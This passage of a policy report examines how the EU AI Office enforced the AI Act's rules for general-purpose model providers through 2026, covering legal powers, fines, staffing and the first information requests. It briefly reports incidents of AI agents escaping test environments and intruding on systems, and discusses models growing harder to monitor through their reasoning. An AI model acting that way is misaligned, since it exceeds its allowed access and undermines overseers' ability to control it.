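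Opinions differ on how well this worked. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026). The larger providers were also hesitant to share the mandatory summary of training content.

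Access to models was a bigger problem. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. By 11 May it had met the company four or five times without discussing access, according to The Star's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026), but OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos from August if needed.

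Outsiders could see even less. Developers published system cards, and critics could examine Anthropic's compliance framework, but full Model Reports go only to the AI Office, which limits what any outside study of adherence can establish. The 2025 comparisons by Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute cover only what companies promised. Assessing the companies' conduct would require the test results and the reasons for each release decision.

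It is uncertain whether the Commission can now fine a company for something it did during the first year, when the duties applied but the power to fine did not. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case against a breach that continued after 2 August 2026, such as a company releasing a model in March 2026 without an adequate risk assessment and still offering it without one in September. It would be much harder to punish a company for reporting a July incident a week late if the report arrived before August.

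### What the Omnibus changed, and what it left alone

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed large parts of the AI Act, but not the duties of model providers. Help Net Security gives the new dates for high-risk systems and the new bans, and EUbusiness the date for older models:

| Date | What starts to apply | Changed by the Omnibus? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | No |
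| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over these providers | No |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | Yes, new |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems | Yes, postponed |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | Yes, postponed |

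If a recruitment software firm builds a high-risk system on Model A in spring 2027, it has until December to meet the high-risk rules. Model A's developer, however, has had to comply with Article 55 from the start. Until December, the developer's work on the model may be the main safeguard that the Act requires.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect premises and interview people when supervising these systems. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office for both the model and the chatbot, though the office's powers differ for each. Before the Omnibus passed, Christoph (2026) warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that these tasks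 would stretch an already understaffed office.

### Models from before August 2025

Under the transition rules for older models, nearly identical products can have very different compliance deadlines. A company that placed a model on the EU market on 31 July 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, while a competitor that released a similar model four days later had to comply at once. A model due in January 2027 gets no transition period.

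The Commission treats later versions of a model as part of the same model, so the first company could argue that a version it fine-tuned in 2026 still has until August 2027 to comply. This argument fits the wording of the rule, but it would exempt a version that might be much more capable than the 2025 version. The problem should shrink as companies replace their older models, and it ends when the deadline passes.

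Until then, the transition also makes it harder to tell who is breaking the law. A company that has not published a summary of its training content may be ignoring Article 53, or it may offer only models from before August 2025.

### The powers, from a question to a fine

The Commission normally begins by asking for information under Article 91. It can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

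If the AI Office read Model A's report in February 2027 and doubted the 10-point margin on the cyber tests, it could ask for the calculation behind the margin and the records of all 200 simulated attacks.

The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission decides what access it needs and by when. That can include the source code, the model's weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can request access equal to or greater than that of the provider's own staff.

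The Commission can also ask the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. This keeps the Commission's tests secret, much as the Code's rules protect outside evaluators' tests.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. These criteria are more precise than the Code's test of independence but difficult to apply strictly, because few organisations can test the most advanced models, and those that can have often worked for the companies that make them.

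Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the 2024 text, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

If the experts use better elicitation and Model A completes 66% of the attacks, which is above the developer's own 60% tier even without a margin, the Commission could require stronger safeguards. It might first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer offers to limit the tools to vetted customers. The Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by changing their behaviour. A binding promise in April might protect the public better than a fine two years later, provided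 someone checks that the company keeps it.

**Article 101** sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million:

0.03 × 500 million = 15 million

If Model A's developer had a turnover of EUR 200 million, its maximum fine would be EUR 15 million, which is 7.5% of that turnover. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum would be EUR 600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent, and it must consider the breach's nature, gravity and duration.

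The maximum fine for withholding information is 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, as Mondaq reports. Article 101 lists refusing a request, giving misleading answers and denying access to a model alongside breaches of the main duties. Christoph gives the maximum as 1% or EUR 7.5 million, which probably comes from Article 99, which covers misleading information about AI systems.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It generally has five years to impose a penalty.

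The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for ignoring the first request. It can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if the matter is urgent and there is *prima facie* evidence of a breach. The implementing act expressly mentions preventing a model from reaching the market. If a whistleblower showed on 10 January 2027 that Model A's developer had invented its test results, the Commission could try to stop the release planned for five days later. The developer might object that an implementing act cannot create such a power, and a court would have to decide.

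### The scientific panel and the reporting tools

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time the new powers took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. His tasks include model testing.

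Besides advising, the panel can issue qualified alerts, which give the Commission a reason to evaluate a model even if the provider has answered every question. This could become one of the panel's most useful functions because the office has few technical staff.

The AI Office also receives information through its complaint tool, its whistleblower tool and its channel for downstream companies. A downstream company's complaint can supply the facts for an information request, though it does not establish that the provider broke the law. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. The whistleblower tool is likely to matter more for systemic risk, because employees can know things that a downstream company could not learn from a model's behaviour, such as that the chief risk officer objected to its release.

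### The first requests for information

The AI Office used Article 91 to request information within a month. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may explain the later date.

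It is also unclear whether the requests were binding. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". A company need not reply to a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 has no separate category of simple requests for models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa, also describes the requests as binding. A provider would therefore have been unwise to assume that a reply was optional.

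The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, without naming them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). There were two strands:

| | Safety and security | Copyright and transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | About 10, with the most advanced models | About 20 |
| Main subjects | Security, external evaluation, monitoring after release | Copyright compliance, summaries of training data |

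The numbers come from an interview with Virkkunen, reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq gives a figure of more than 30 for the copyright strand alone, but that is probably the total for all strands. Mondaq adds that the companies in the copyright strand, on which the office was using its formal power, had not published detailed summaries or taken part in the informal dialogues.

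In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code and were already talking to the AI Office. Signing may earn a company more trust, as the Commission has promised, but it does not exempt the company from formal questions.

The office sent guidance on external evaluation along with the safety questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen went further in November and described having outside experts test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Only the Code expressly requires such testing, so a company that has not signed it could reasonably dispute her statement.

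By 9 November the companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they satisfied the office.

### From the incidents to the November questions

The summer's incidents with AI agents put more pressure on the Commission. On 31 July, after both companies had informed it of their incidents, an official said only that the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express.

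Regnier was blunter on 11 September, after further incidents came to light. He said it was "high time" for these providers to put their house in order and "get their advanced models under control", and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was answering a journalist's question and announced no measure against any company.

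In mid-October several outlets reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had sent requests about the incidents because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen herself spoke more generally of requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August letters. An information request is only a preliminary step, so "investigation" was probably too strong.

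The questions about specific incidents seem to have followed on Friday 6 November, 14 weeks after the official's remark. Virkkunen explained that the office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know:

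- how many incidents there had been and where they affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest

Much of the monitoring that the Code expects depends on reading what a model writes while it reasons. If that text becomes less informative, a company could comply fully with its Framework and still miss an agent that was about to break into another company's servers.

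According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the Act's rules to a model during a test, but would do so if the model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This is a sensible policy but a debatable reading of Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release regardless of its effects. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of an AI system, not for an agent's escape. The Commission would need the official's theory only if no released model was involved, and it could well lose that case in court.

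The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, order or finding of non-compliance against a model provider by early December 2026. On 9 November, Virkkunen still described opening an investigation as possible.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ slightly. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official who counted 145 people in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on safety. The counts of 36, 38 and 40 are all far below the 100 safety staff that the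 chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter had asked for.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

If ten companies each had three models that needed a report every six months, the office would receive 60 reports a year. That is fewer than two for each member of its 38-person team, so it should be able to read them all carefully despite the staff shortage. However, it could not repeat many of the tests. If one thorough evaluation occupied six people for four months, five would take ten person-years, more than a quarter of the team's annual working time. The same people also have to handle incident reports, develop standards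 for outside evaluators and answer companies' questions.

Outside help can fill part of the gap. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate lot for evaluating agents, and it can appoint experts for individual evaluations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. This was a clear improvement on the spring. But AI Office staff still have to choose the right questions and recognise poor answers, and a contractor cannot decide whether a risk is acceptable.

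### How firmly to enforce

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major accident. She thought it could address cyber risk first, but should not wait for a "warning shot" before addressing biological risks and loss of control.

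Some businesses also want firm enforcement. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, whose members often build on other companies' models, complained in July that Europe had said nothing about the Hugging Face intrusion.

In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent a similar appeal to the EU's heads of government, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, they want the Commission to follow its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims, such as the compute they used, because the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The second demand is more important, because a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25 would escape Article 55, and the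 AI Office would receive no Model Report that could reveal the mistake.

The political argument for restraint in enforcement comes mainly from Washington. When the Commission announced an EUR 890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, another EU technology law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. The Commission has to weigh that threat, but it concerns trade rather than model safety. It also applies to almost any large penalty, because many of the leading developers are American.

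Meta has complained of legal uncertainty, and the disputes over testing, external evaluators and serious incidents support its complaint. While experts were drafting the Code, providers also warned that there were too few qualified evaluators. Virkkunen acknowledges that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that the work takes expertise and time. A fine based on a contested test could fail in court and weaken the AI Office. Companies may also share less in informal talks if they expect their admissions to be used as evidence. However, the larger providers' reluctance in the first year suggests that a cooperative approach has limits too.

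The Digital Services Act is a useful comparison. Its main duties for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph believes the proceedings persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. On that timetable, it is unremarkable that the Commission had imposed no fines under the AI Act by December 2026. No formal proceedings were publicly known by then either, which is a little slow, although the team behind the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

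The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the objections are to fines and recalls, and the AI Office can do a great deal without either. It should evaluate at least one leading model itself in the first year, preferably for cyber offence, where the tests are fairly good. That would show whether companies' own results can be trusted and whether the access rules work in practice. The first fines should be for breaches that do not depend on disputed science, such as late incident reports and misleading answers. The November questions are well suited to this because, if a company's reply leaves out an incident that journalists or its own engineers have documented, the Commission can prove the omission without first settling how dangerous the model was.
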